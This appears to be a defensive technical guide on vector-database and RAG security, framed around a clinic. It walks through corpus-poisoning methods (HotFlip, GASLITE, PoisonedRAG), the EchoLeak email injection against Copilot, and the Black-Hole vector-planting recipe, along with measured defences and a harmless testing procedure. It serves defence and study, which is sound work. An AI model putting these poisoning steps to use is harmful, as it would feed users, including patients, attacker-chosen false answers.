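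The clinic then has to trust the maker of the processor instead of the hosting company. He et al. add that the provider would have to rebuild its system, but they don't measure the speed. The operator can still see when queries arrive, how long they take and, in many designs, which parts of memory the program uses. Hardware flaws could reveal more.

Chakraborttii and colleagues suggest, but haven't built, a system that moves the search into a storage drive with its own processor. The drive would decrypt the vectors and follow the HNSW links, so readable vectors would never reach the main computer, even if an intruder controlled it.

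### Choosing by threat

The table leaves out differential privacy and TextCrafter, because neither has yet shown useful search together with strong protection.

| Threat | Suitable protection | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| A thief takes a disk or a backup | Encrypted files, with the keys stored elsewhere | Everything, if the thief also gets the keys |
| A thief copies the live vectors but has no key and knows none of the texts | A secret rotation, with its key kept off the database server | Distances between documents, which may reveal the rotation |
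| The thief also knows some of the texts | Separate rotations for many cells, as in SHARD | The prefix, the lengths and the distances within each cell |
| The search provider reads queries | STEER for modest protection, or an encrypted query | The documents that each search involves; with STEER, often the subject as well |
| The hosting company reads stored documents | Search on the clinic's own machines, or protected hardware | With protected hardware, timing, memory patterns and any flaw in the processor |
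| A user with a valid login searches for other people's documents | The permission filter, since none of the defences in this section helps | Whatever the filter misses |

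## Testing whether planted text can capture searches

None of the defences that protect stolen vectors keeps a false leaflet out of the search results. The clinic's software embeds, rotates or encrypts every incoming document, so planted text is in the same space as genuine text. Anyone who can add a document, for instance through the clinic's feedback form, can therefore try to get it into the top search results.

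### Aiming at the middle of a group of questions

An attacker seldom knows exactly what people will type, but can collect or invent typical questions q₁ to qₙ. The aim is then a text a whose vector φ(a) has the highest average similarity to all of them:

maximise (1/n) Σᵢ qᵢ · φ(a) = q̄ · φ(a)

Here q̄ is the centroid of the questions. The two sides are equal because an average of dot products is the dot product with the average. So an attacker can target a thousand questions by placing one text near their centroid, without seeing any of the other documents.

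Suppose the clinic's patients ask three questions about metformin. The centroid of the questions' embeddings is (0.87, 0.2, 0.2), or (0.95, 0.22, 0.22) when scaled to length 1. The table shows each question's cosine similarity to a planted passage at that scaled position and to the three genuine documents.

| Question | Vector | Planted passage | Nausea leaflet | Appointments | Opening hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
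| "Side effects of metformin" | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.89 | **0.96** | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| "When should I take metformin?" | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | **0.89** | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| "What is metformin?" | (1, 0, 0) | **0.95** | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0 |

The planted passage ranks first for two questions and second for the other. Its average cosine with the questions is 0.91, which equals the length of the centroid before scaling and is the highest average any unit vector can reach. If the questions have little in common, the centroid is short. For 100 questions at right angles to one another, its length is 0.1, so one passage can't be close to all of them. Attackers who want to reach many subjects therefore sort the questions into clusters and write one passage for each cluster.

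Finding a text for the chosen position is harder than finding the position, because tokens can't be adjusted by small amounts. If the attacker has a copy of the encoder, calculus helps. The gradient g at one token shows how the score would respond to a small change in that token's starting vector e. Replacing the token with another, whose starting vector is e′, should then change the score by about

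g · (e′ − e)

This estimate takes so little computation that the program can make it for every token in the vocabulary. The program then runs the encoder on the most promising replacements, keeps the one with the best actual score, and moves on to another token. This method is called HotFlip.

### The original attack and its repetition

In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) used this method to capture questions the attacker had never seen. Each planted passage had 50 tokens and began as a random passage from the collection. The program made 5,000 rounds of replacements and tried 100 candidates in each, for a total of up to half a million versions of a passage.

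They attacked five encoders: Contriever, a further-trained version of Contriever, two versions of DPR, and ANCE. An attack succeeded if at least one planted passage appeared in the top 20 results. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, later reran the original code and added a faster version. The table gives success rates on Natural Questions, which has about 2.7 million passages.

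| Encoder | 1 passage, original | 50 passages, original | 50 passages, repeated | 50 passages, faster version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Contriever, further trained | 0.5% | 80.9% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 28.3% | 24.4% | 31.5% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 18.8% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 34.3% | 34.5% | 43.4% |

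The original attack captured at least half of the questions on every encoder with 500 planted passages, less than 0.02 per cent of the collection. Most of the repeated results are close to the originals. The largest discrepancy is for the further-trained Contriever, where one passage captured 48.4 per cent of questions in the repetition and 0.5 per cent in the original. Li and colleagues suspect a typing error and wrote to Zhong and colleagues, but received no answer before publishing.

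The faster version compares each candidate with the centroid of a batch of questions instead of with each question. This cut the time per passage from four hours to 15 minutes on the same hardware.

Planted passages worked on collections they weren't made for. Fifty passages built from Natural Questions captured 94.1 per cent of questions in a financial collection and 69.6 per cent in a collection of arguments. This test used only the original Contriever, though, which is unusually easy to attack.

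Passages built for one encoder rarely worked on another. Zhong and colleagues found success rates below 0.5 per cent between the two versions of Contriever and no successes between unrelated encoders. Most transfers between the seven encoders that Li and colleagues tried also had a success rate of 0.0 per cent. The attacks on semantic caches described earlier transferred more often, in 50 to 87 per cent of cases. One likely reason is that a cache entry only has to pass a fixed threshold for one question, while a planted passage has to outrank millions of others.

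### Attacks without any questions

Li and colleagues also tested an attack that needs no sample questions and instead targets the centroids of groups of documents. On both versions of Contriever, planted passages amounting to 0.01 per cent of the collection captured over 80 per cent of questions in two small collections. In the smaller collection, of 8,674 documents, 0.01 per cent is about one passage. The same attack had little effect on DPR or on Dragon+, a newer encoder.

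*Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis, Lupart and colleagues, 2025) replaced the token-by-token search with a small network that changes the vectors the encoder computes for each token of an existing document. A separate model then turns the changed vectors back into text. The network is trained to keep the new vectors near the old ones while changing as many words as possible. The output ranks about where the original document did but is useless to a reader, so the attack degrades search without promoting any message.

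The new method takes about two minutes per document, roughly a quarter of the time the accelerated HotFlip needs. Its text is also more natural by perplexity, a measure that filters can use to detect gibberish. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so gibberish scores high. On Natural Questions, the average perplexity was 231 for the new method and 8,022 for HotFlip.

The new method reached the top ten less often than HotFlip on all six collections, although Li, Lupart and colleagues call the two comparable in strength. On Natural Questions, it succeeded in 49 per cent of the attacked rankings, compared with 77 per cent for HotFlip. On most collections, it transferred better than HotFlip to four other ranking models, including a reranker. However, the attack that transferred best replaced 30 per cent of a document's words at random, which suggests that transfer depends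 largely on how much of the original wording remains.

### Ten passages on one subject

Most attackers have a subject in mind, such as a product or a public figure. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) therefore gave their attack half of the available questions about a subject and measured its success on the other half. Each planted passage begins with the attacker's message in plain words and ends with 100 tokens, the only part the program optimises.

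They also fixed a flaw in the older attack. It optimises a list of tokens, but an attacker submits text, which the tokenizer may split into different tokens from the optimised ones. Partly for this reason, the older attack did worse on some encoders than repeating the question in the passage.

Planting ten passages among 8.8 million was enough to reach the top ten results for more than half of the unseen questions on six of nine encoders. When the attacker knew the exact question, a single planted passage ranked first every time on every encoder. Capturing questions on all subjects was much harder. Even 100 passages reached the top ten for only 5 to 20 per cent of questions on most encoders, as we would expect from the short centroid.

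Ben-Tov and Sharif also tried three encoders built on newer or larger models. The small Qwen3 encoder was about as vulnerable to attacks on a single subject as the average of the original nine, and Stella, with 1.5 billion parameters, was slightly less vulnerable. All three failed completely when the attacker knew the question. In these tests, the attacker had a copy of the encoder. Anyone can download Qwen3, but closed commercial services don't release their encoders.

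Encoders that rank by dot product were generally easier to attack than those that rank by cosine, because the program can also raise a passage's score by making its vector longer. Cosine encoders that crowd their vectors into a narrow cone seemed easier to attack than other cosine encoders. Crowding makes the centroid of even unrelated questions long, so one passage can be fairly close to all of them. The team reports a correlation and hasn't shown that crowding causes the weakness.

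In one demonstration, they promoted an invented phone brand in a collection that mentioned many real ones. Ten copies of a plain advertisement didn't reach the top ten results for any question. After they added optimised endings to the ten passages, the brand appeared in the top ten for 76.2 per cent of unseen questions about buying a phone. The iPhone, with about 115,000 passages mentioning it or its maker, appeared for 75 per cent.

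### From the search result to the answer

In RAG, the attacker usually wants to change the answer as well as the search results. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) splits this goal into two conditions. The retrieval condition requires the planted text to be among the passages the search returns. The generation condition requires the language model to give the attacker's answer when it reads that text.

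The simplest attack uses a separate piece of text for each condition. A copy of the target question gets the passage retrieved, and a short false account written by another language model supplies the wrong answer. The attacker needs no access to the encoder, because almost any encoder will place a text that begins with the question close to the question itself.

The researchers chose 100 questions from each of three collections and planted five texts per question. The system retrieved five passages for each question. The table shows what each ingredient contributes on Natural Questions, with Google's PaLM 2 writing the answers.

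| Planted text | Share of the five places it took | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false account alone | 48% | 69% |
| A command to give the false answer, including the question | 73% | 62% |
| The question and the false account | 96% | 97% |

The combined text also succeeded for 99 per cent of questions in HotpotQA, whose questions draw on several facts, and for 91 per cent in MS MARCO. Results for seven other language models were similar. The planted texts reached the top five for only 0.3 per cent of 1,000 unrelated questions, so an operator who checks the system with ordinary questions would probably not notice them.

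On HotpotQA, the false account worked every time without the question placed before it. Ordinary misinformation on the right subject can be enough, and such text contains nothing odd for a filter to detect. This fits the finding by Fayyaz and colleagues that encoders ranked short passages with a false answer above longer ones with the correct answer.

An attack counted as successful if the answer contained the target phrase. When the team checked GPT-4's answers by hand, the success rate on Natural Questions fell from 97 to 92 per cent. The questions all had short factual answers, and the language models date from 2023 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current models. A newer language model might be better at noticing a contradiction, but it would not by itself keep the planted text out of the five places.

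Ben-Tov and Sharif tested both steps on OpenWebUI, a popular chat program, with GPT-4o-mini as the language model. They used the seven Harry Potter novels as the collection, hid ten passages hostile to Harry in the first novel, and asked 20 questions about him. For 13 questions, the three retrieved passages included at least one planted passage, but only 7 answers turned negative. The program split the books into its own chunks, which joined the planted passages to ordinary text, but they could still be retrieved.

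*PoisonedRAG* needs several planted texts per question, which a careful operator might notice. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question and reports better results than earlier attacks on several datasets.

### EchoLeak: an email written to be retrieved

In June 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's emails and files to answer questions. An outsider could email an employee and wait for Copilot to retrieve the message while answering one of the employee's questions. The employee didn't have to open the email.

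The attacker couldn't know what the employee would ask, so the researchers proposed "RAG spraying", which means sending a long email with sections on many common office subjects. Once the system splits the email into chunks, each section gets its own vector, and together they cover many more possible questions than one vector could. This is a manual version of the clustering in Zhong and colleagues' attack, and it requires no gradients. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that it had affected no customers, so EchoLeak shows only that the attack was possible in a major product.

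### Tampered encoders

An attacker who can change the encoder could train it to place any query containing a chosen phrase near one document and to encode all other queries normally, without having to craft the document's text. Ordinary benchmarks would not reveal the change because none of their queries contain the phrase. Zou and colleagues consider such attacks difficult when a system uses an encoder from a large company. A copy that a stranger has uploaded under a similar name is riskier. The clinic should download the encoder from its publisher, record a cryptographic hash of the files, and check the hash whenever it installs the encoder on another machine. The clinic can also embed a few hundred fixed texts and compare the vectors with earlier ones, which would reveal an accidental change but probably not one triggered by a hidden phrase.

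### What the defences achieve

The table lists defences with measured results. The attacks in it were not adapted to the defence.

| Defence | Attack | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting the length of vectors | Zhong and colleagues, on Contriever | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Keyword search (BM25) in place of vector search | Zhong and colleagues' passages for Contriever | 99.4% | 0% |
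| Rewording the question before searching | *PoisonedRAG*, three collections | 91–99% | 79–93% |
| Removing exact duplicates | *PoisonedRAG*, three collections | 91–99% | 91–99% |
| Retrieving 50 passages instead of 5 | *PoisonedRAG*, HotpotQA | 99% | 41% |

As a defence, Zhong and colleagues shortened every document vector longer than 1.75 to that length. This nearly stopped the attack but lowered ordinary search accuracy from 56.7 to 53.4 per cent. (The formula printed in their paper has the fraction upside down and would make long vectors longer.) Systems that scale all vectors to length 1 already have this protection, but it only removes the advantage an attacker gains from long vectors. Attacks designed for cosine similarity still work because they rely on the vector's direction.

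**Filtering unlikely text.** In the original study, GPT-2 could separate the planted passages from Wikipedia text almost perfectly, because HotFlip produces gibberish. Ben-Tov and Sharif added a penalty for unlikely text to their own attack. The new passages had ordinary perplexities, and the attack kept most of its success after filtering. *PoisonedRAG* gets past such filters without an added penalty, since its texts consist of a normal question and fluent prose. A perplexity filter is still worth having because it takes little compute and catches careless attackers, but passing it is weak evidence that a document is safe.

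**Keyword search beside vector search.** *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that hybrid search has become the mainstream design. It should weaken attacks built from gibberish. With the merging formula described earlier, 1/(60 + rank), a planted passage that ranks first by vectors but is missing from the keyword list scores 0.0164, less than any document in the top 61 of both lists. But hybrid search is a poor defence against *PoisonedRAG*, because a text that repeats the patient's question would rank high in both.

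**Reranking.** A reranker scores passages by relevance, so it can rank false planted text highly if the text is relevant. Zou and colleagues' attack succeeded for 70 to 82 per cent of questions even against CRAG, a system that uses a separate model to check the quality of retrieved passages. Gibberish passages that Li, Lupart and colleagues had made for one encoder also affected a reranker, and did so more often than they affected DPR. In a small trial with 7,000 examples, retraining the encoder to reject such passages lowered the attack's success by only 7.9 per cent on average.

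The language model can answer from each retrieved passage separately, and the software can then take the most common answer. If five passages are retrieved, a single planted text gets only one vote. But the planted texts in *PoisonedRAG* took nearly all five places on Natural Questions, so their answer would win the vote. The method also needs several genuine passages that answer the question. If only one leaflet lists metformin's side effects, a planted text ties with it. Each question takes five runs of the model instead of one, and the method can't combine facts from two documents.

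**Control of sources.** All the attacks in this section require the attacker to get text into the collection. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could maliciously edit at least 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's documents, so a collection copied from open websites needs more care than a folder that three pharmacists maintain. For medical questions, the clinic could search only documents that staff have approved. It could also limit each source to one of the five places, so that an attacker with a single account could fill only one. Neither rule depends on recognising an attack from its wording, so better-written planted text won't get around them. They won't stop a dishonest or careless insider, and approval takes staff time.

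### Planting marked documents

The clinic can measure its own exposure with harmless text. The phone test is a good model because its invented brand couldn't appear in the results by accident. The clinic could plant a statement that its metformin leaflet also comes in a "Quillambra edition". The name means nothing, so any result or answer that contains it must come from the test. The statement should contain no medical advice or commands. The tester should preferably work on a copy of the system and must not put the text on a public website, where other systems might collect it.

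1. Collect about 200 real questions on one subject. Use half to prepare the planted texts and keep the other half for measuring.
2. Run the measuring questions before planting anything, and save the results.
3. Submit the texts by the route an outsider would use, such as the feedback form. Then the system's own checks, filters and chunking apply to them.
4. Start with the plain statement, then replace it with a version that opens with typical questions. If attackers can download the encoder, test a version optimised on a local copy too.
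5. Record the share of questions for which a marked text reaches the vector search's top ten, the passages in the prompt, and the answer.

Here are invented results for ten planted texts of each kind and 100 measuring questions:

| Planted text | Top ten of the vector search | Five passages in the prompt | Answer mentions the edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain statement | 6 | 2 | 1 |
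| Typical questions, then the statement | 38 | 14 | 8 |
| Optimised on a copy of the encoder | 71 | 3 | 0 |

In this example, the optimised text dominates the vector search, but keyword search and the reranker remove almost all of it. The text containing typical questions gets through more often, even though writing it takes no technical skill. The clinic should therefore focus on controlling sources, not on a better gibberish filter. With 100 questions, a count of 14 could reflect a true rate of roughly 8 to 22 per cent, and even with a count of zero the true rate could be about 3 per cent.

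A tester who doesn't want to create optimised text can estimate its effect from vectors alone. They compute the centroid of the preparation questions' vectors, scale it to length 1, and count how many of the measuring questions would have it in their top ten results. This works for encoders that rank by cosine. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's experiments, the real attack was nearly as successful as the ideal vectors, so the estimate somewhat overstates the threat but is still realistic.

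Afterwards, the tester deletes the marked documents and runs the questions again. If the invented name still appears, the likely cause is a chunk that the deletion missed or a semantic cache that stored one of the test answers.

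## Testing for vectors that attract most searches

Some positions in an embedding space attract searches on almost any subject, and an attacker who can write vectors directly can put one there without carefully worded text. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a few stored vectors are usually near neighbours of far more queries than the rest, even if nobody has tampered with the store. Researchers call these vectors hubs and the effect hubness. An attacker can create a hub far stronger than any natural one.

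### A hub count on ten searches

Natural hubs are a nuisance in ordinary search. *scikit-hubness* (2019), which describes a software package for measuring them, mentions odd music recommendations as one effect. It also describes antihubs, items that never appear among any other item's neighbours. According to *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021), the number of times each item appears as a neighbour becomes more uneven as the number of dimensions grows. However, *Down with the Hierarchy* (2024) reports that hubs speed up searches through graphs of linked neighbours, such as HNSW.

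To find hubs, an auditor runs a set of queries and counts how often each record appears among the top k results. Suppose the clinic has ten records, runs ten queries and looks at the top two results for each. A record then appears twice on average among the 20 results.

| Record | Medicines (4 queries) | Appointments (3 queries) | Payment and parking (3 queries) | Total | Robust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
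| Unknown record | 3 | 2 | 2 | **7** | **7.4** |
| Glossary of drug names | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Appointments page | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Opening hours | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Invoice guide | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Nausea leaflet | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.7 |
| Insulin leaflet | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.7 |
| Refund form | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.7 |
| Parking map | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.7 |
| Dosing leaflet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.0 |

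The robust score measures how far a count lies from the median, which is 1.5 here. The usual yardstick would be the standard deviation, but the unknown record inflates it so much that its own score would be only 2.7. The robust score instead uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance of the counts from their median, which is 0.5:

score = (count − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the result comparable with ordinary standard deviations. For the unknown record, the score is 5.5 / 0.74, or 7.4.

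The glossary also has an above-average count, but all its appearances are for questions about medicines, as we would expect. The unknown record appears for every subject. Entropy expresses this difference as a number. If pᵢ is the share of a record's appearances that fall in group i, and there are g groups of queries, the spread is

spread = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ / log g

It is 0.98 for the unknown record, close to the maximum of 1, and 0 for the glossary. The auditor should now read the unknown record.

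A single figure can also show how evenly places are shared across the whole store. *Are we describing the same sound?* (2024), a study of words for piano performances, uses the Robin Hood index, which is the share of places that would have to move from one record to another for every record to have the same number. In the clinic's example it is 6 out of 20, or 30 per cent.

### Why the centre is close to almost everything

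Let c be the centroid of the stored vectors. We can write a stored vector as c + r and a query as c + s, where r and s are the parts that differ from the average. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that r and s both have length 1. Then the squared distance from the query to the stored vector is

‖s − r‖² = 2 − 2 cos(r, s)

and the squared distance from the query to the centroid is ‖s‖² = 1.

In many dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two random directions in 768 dimensions is typically within about 0.04 of zero, so the squared distance to an unrelated document is about 2, while the squared distance to the centroid is about 1. A genuine match is closer than the centroid only if its squared distance, 2 − 2 cos(r, s), is less than 1, so cos(r, s) must exceed 0.5.

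Natural hubs are a milder case of the same effect. If one document's r has length 0.9 instead of 1, its squared distance from an unrelated query is about 1.81. That makes it closer to the query than over 99 per cent of the other unrelated documents, although its text is no more relevant. *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification* (2018) calls this bias towards the middle "spatial centrality". *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) calls hubs that arise only in this way "nuisance hubs", because their closeness to their neighbours is not guaranteed to be meaningful.

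Documents on the same topic are not perpendicular, which limits how many searches a vector at the global centre can attract. Suppose that r and s share a topic component t with a squared length of 0.6, and that their remainders are perpendicular, each with a squared length of 0.4. Then cos(r, s) is 0.6, and the squared distance between query and document is 0.8. Any document on the right topic is therefore closer to the query than the global centroid, whose squared distance is still 1.

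But the centre of that topic's cluster is at c + t, and its squared distance from the query is only 0.4. A document is closer to the query than this only if the cosine between their remainders is above 0.5, so cos(r, s) must exceed 0.8. An attacker who places vectors at the centre of every cluster therefore outranks many documents on the right topic and all the unrelated ones.

Scaling vectors to length 1 helps a little. If all genuine vectors have length 1, their centroid has a shorter length, m. When the database also scales the planted vector to length 1, the same calculation lowers the threshold for a genuine match from 0.5 to m/(1 + m). This threshold is 0.47 for vectors crowded into a narrow cone (m = 0.9) and 0.23 for well-spread vectors (m = 0.3).

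Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, proved a more general version for normally distributed vectors. The centroid is probably closer to a given vector than any other stored vector is, if the number of dimensions with substantial variation is large compared with the logarithm of the number of stored vectors. Using variances measured on real embeddings, they found that this condition holds for a million 768-dimensional vectors, with a failure probability of at most 10 per cent.

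Their measurements are less extreme. In stores of 100,000 passages, the global centroid was the nearest point for only 39 to 66 per cent of the vectors, depending on the encoder. A normal distribution has no topics, which probably explains the gap. With the centres of small clusters instead of the global one, the share stayed above 84 per cent at every store size they tried. (These figures are for Euclidean distance. With cosine and cluster centres, it stayed above 74 per cent.)

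### One picture for 21,000 captions

Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) gave the first demonstration on modern encoders in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*. They attacked systems that place texts and images in the same space to find images from a written description.

The attacker starts with any picture, such as an advertisement, and computes the centroid of the vectors for 100 sample captions. A program then changes each of the picture's colour values by at most 16 out of 255 to bring the picture's vector as close to the centroid as possible. People still see its original content.

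The team added one such picture to a collection of 5,000 and searched with 25,000 captions, five for each genuine picture. The crafted picture was the top result for 21,136 captions, compared with 102 for the most common natural hub.

The attack benefits from a gap between image and text embeddings. In the encoder behind this result, captions had an average cosine of 0.311 with their own pictures and 0.454 with the centroid of the captions. The crafted picture's average cosine with the captions was 0.392, so on average it was closer to them than their own pictures were. When the searches used images instead of captions, crafted pictures came first for only 4 to 20 per cent of queries. These results therefore don't carry over directly to a store where both queries and documents are text.

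A single hub can also take only one place per search. The share of relevant pictures in the top ten fell only slightly, from 81.0 to 79.8 per cent. A person who scrolls past the advertisement still finds the right picture, but a system that uses only the first result misses it.

Zhang and colleagues also made hubs for a single subject. When they used the centroid of a cluster of similar captions, the hub ranked first for every caption in that cluster and for 8.6 per cent of the others. Such a hub is harder to notice because most searches never return it.

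### The Black-Hole Attack

An image can change by tiny amounts, but a text can't. The Black-Hole Attack, which Li and colleagues published in April 2026, avoids this problem by writing vectors straight into the database:

1. The attacker exports stored vectors and sorts them into clusters.
2. They compute the centroid of each cluster.
3. They create several vectors very close to each centroid and attach any text they like, such as a link to a fraudulent website.
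4. They write these records into the database.

An attacker can plant vectors that appear in many search results without knowing any of the queries. In tests, planted vectors making up about 1 per cent of the store filled roughly 30 per cent of top-ten places when they were all at the global centre, and roughly 80 per cent when they were divided among 100 cluster centres.

The table shows the share of top-ten search results that were planted vectors in stores of 100,000 passages. The tests used cluster centres, cosine similarity and an exact search.

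| Encoder | HotpotQA | MS MARCO | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 93.7% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| BGE | 94.7% | 71.4% | 81.2% |
| GTE | 72.5% | 57.9% | 64.5% |

An appendix to the revised paper lists lower shares, 53 to 77 per cent, for the same 1 per cent, so 80 per cent is too high as a general estimate. The abstract's figure of 99.85 per cent is instead the share of queries with at least one planted vector in the top ten. With Euclidean distance, planted vectors took even more of the places in Contriever's stores, 97 to 99 per cent, which is consistent with the higher threshold in the derivation.

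The 1 per cent figure follows from the set-up. In a store of 100,000, it means 1,000 planted vectors, an average of ten for each of the 100 clusters, which is just enough to fill a list of ten results. Raising the share to 1.5 per cent hardly improved the attack. At 0.1 per cent, or about one vector per cluster, planted vectors still took 19 to 31 per cent of the places in Contriever's results. That could be enough for an attacker who needs only one false passage in each prompt.

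The attack was weaker on vectors with fewer dimensions, as the theory predicts. It took only 11 to 26 per cent of the places in the search results on three older collections with 96 to 128 dimensions, none of which came from modern text encoders.

The team also attacked a RAG system. Its F1 score, which measures word overlap between its answers and the correct ones, fell from 49.7 to 24.6 on HotpotQA and from 20.9 to 3.2 on a harder collection. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model still answered some questions from what it had learned in training.

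### The access the attack needs

The attacker has to estimate the centres and get the vectors into the store. Li and colleagues describe four situations:

- The attacker can export the whole database.
- They can export part of it, which is enough to estimate the centres.
- They download a public dataset that comes with ready-made vectors, add their own, and publish the altered version for others to install.
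- They compute vectors for a similar collection and use its centres instead.

A stolen application key with read and write permission is enough for the first. The public dataset should worry a careful operator most because it requires no break-in. If the clinic downloads a collection of drug leaflets and their vectors that contains planted records, its own staff install those records.

Inserting a vector at a centre is much easier than composing a text whose embedding falls there. The vector is an average of other vectors, so computing it takes a few lines of code and no access to the encoder. Li and colleagues measured the distances and found almost no genuine vectors near the global centroid or the centres of individual clusters. This makes sense, since averaging the vectors of hundreds of passages on metformin, insulin and diet gives a vector that doesn't represent any particular passage.

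In *When Global Gating Is Enough*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) tried to reach such positions with text, using HotFlip, the token-replacement method from the planted-text attacks, to write 32-token strings. The strings' vectors came fairly close to the ideal position, with an average cosine of 0.864, but the strings were gibberish that a reader or a perplexity filter could notice. An attacker with write access can attach fluent text to the vector instead.

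### Correcting for hubness

Researchers had developed ways to reduce natural hubness long before these attacks. Li and colleagues tried four of them on Contriever vectors:

- **ZN** gives every coordinate the same average and spread.
- **CL2** subtracts the average vector and scales the result to length 1.
- **noHub** rearranges the vectors to cover a sphere evenly while keeping neighbours together.
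- **TCPR** changes the query, removing the part that points towards the average of its nearest neighbours.

The last column of the table shows how many of the original top-ten results remained after the correction in a store without planted vectors.

| Correction | Top-ten places taken by planted vectors | Original results kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81–94% | 100% |
| ZN | 65–83% | 86–90% |
| CL2 | 2–12% | 59–77% |
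| noHub | 1–47% | 5–11% |
| TCPR | 0.1% | 1–2% |

CL2 is the only usable compromise, but it replaces between a quarter and two fifths of the results. Some of the new results may be just as good, because the test only compared the lists of results and didn't check whether the documents answered the question. The clinic would have to measure the loss on its own questions. An attacker who knows about the correction could also compute cluster centres from the corrected vectors, which this test didn't cover.

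Querybank normalisation adjusts the match scores instead of the vectors. The operator collects typical queries and records how well each stored item matches them. The method then lowers the later scores of items that often rank first for these queries. Zhang and colleagues found that this slightly improved ordinary image search and stopped general hubs from ranking first, which they had done for 85.1 per cent of queries. Hubs for one cluster of captions still ranked first for 95.3 per cent of their target queries, because the collected queries included too few on that subject. The operator must also update the records whenever the stored items change, because a new hub goes uncorrected until then.

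### Finding hubs and removing them

Removing a few suspicious records does not change the rest of the search. Li and colleagues used 1 per cent of the stored vectors, drawn from every cluster, as test queries and counted how often each stored vector appeared in the results. Most vectors in a large store never appear, so the median of all counts would be zero. The team therefore took the median count among vectors that appeared at least once, and deleted any vector whose count was more than twice that median.

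This cut the planted vectors' share of places from 94 to 1 per cent on HotpotQA and from 81 to 1 per cent on MS MARCO, but only from 83 to 32 per cent on Natural Questions. The team attributes the weaker result to natural hubs in that collection, which make the planted ones stand out less. In clean stores, the method deleted about one vector in a thousand and left more than 99 per cent of results unchanged. Its main drawback is the extra round of searches, which grows quickly as the store gets larger.

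*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a free scanner, developed mainly at Cisco and released that February. The scanner combines the robust score and the spread from the clinic's example with other measures, and gives more weight to appearances near the top of a list. The team planted ten hubs among about 5,000 images. The ten highest-scoring records included nine of the hubs, and the top 20 included all ten. In a collection of financial texts, the five planted hubs had the five highest scores.

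Spread helps detect only general hubs, averaging 0.92 for those and 0.06 for hubs aimed at one subject. Another measure, stability, tests whether a record still appears after noise is added to the queries. Hubs made by gradual optimisation lost under 4 per cent of their appearances, but hubs made by averaging document vectors lost up to 68 per cent. Since the Black-Hole Attack also averages vectors, an auditor shouldn't clear a record just because noise reduces its appearances.

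To estimate false alarms, Habler and colleagues scanned a million web passages with no planted hubs. One passage in a thousand scored above 5.0, but none reached 10, while the planted hubs in earlier tests had scored 13 to 17. The gap looks large, but the two sets of scores come from different collections, and the stores with planted hubs were 200 times smaller. The attackers in these tests also didn't know about the scanner, and the researchers left attackers who adapt to it for future work.

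Pathak and Sharma found that scores by subject added nothing on any of five encoders, but scanning by subject did help in a test by Habler and colleagues, who planted ten hubs aimed at one subject and 15 general hubs. A general scan gave the ten subject hubs unusually high scores, but general hubs filled its list of ten alerts. A scan limited to queries on that subject found all ten. A longer list might have included them without a second scan, but an auditor with a short list should scan by subject too.

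### Checking vectors before they enter

A periodic scan leaves a new hub active until the next scan. Pathak and Sharma propose a gate that tests each document before it enters the index. The gate stores 5,571 sample queries and the score of each query's tenth-best result. It holds a new document for review if the document would beat that score, and so enter the top ten, for more than about 0.07 per cent of the queries, or roughly four.

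The gate stopped all the general hubs that the team placed directly in the space, and on average 91 per cent of those made from HotFlip text. It added about 3 per cent to the time taken to store a document. It held only 1.2 per cent of random genuine documents, but 86 per cent of natural hubs, which are popular, harmless documents. The gate can't distinguish these from planted ones, so someone has to check where the held documents came from.

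An attacker can also spread the attack across many documents. If each document ranks in the top ten for only three sample queries, the gate admits them all, and about 1,900 of them could cover all 5,571 queries. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) argues that checks at admission are fundamentally limited against such coordinated poisoning, and that defences must continue after documents are admitted.

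A vector planted by a direct write doesn't match its text, and none of these counts check for that mismatch. If the clinic embeds the text "Please visit this website" again, the result will be far from the centre of the metformin cluster. An auditor can re-embed a random sample of records with the original encoder and prefix, and compare the results with the stored vectors. Unless a record was planted, the cosine between its new and stored vectors should be 1, apart from small differences due to compression or rounding. If 1 per cent of the records are planted, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If only 0.1 per cent are planted, the sample has to be about 3,000 for the same chance.

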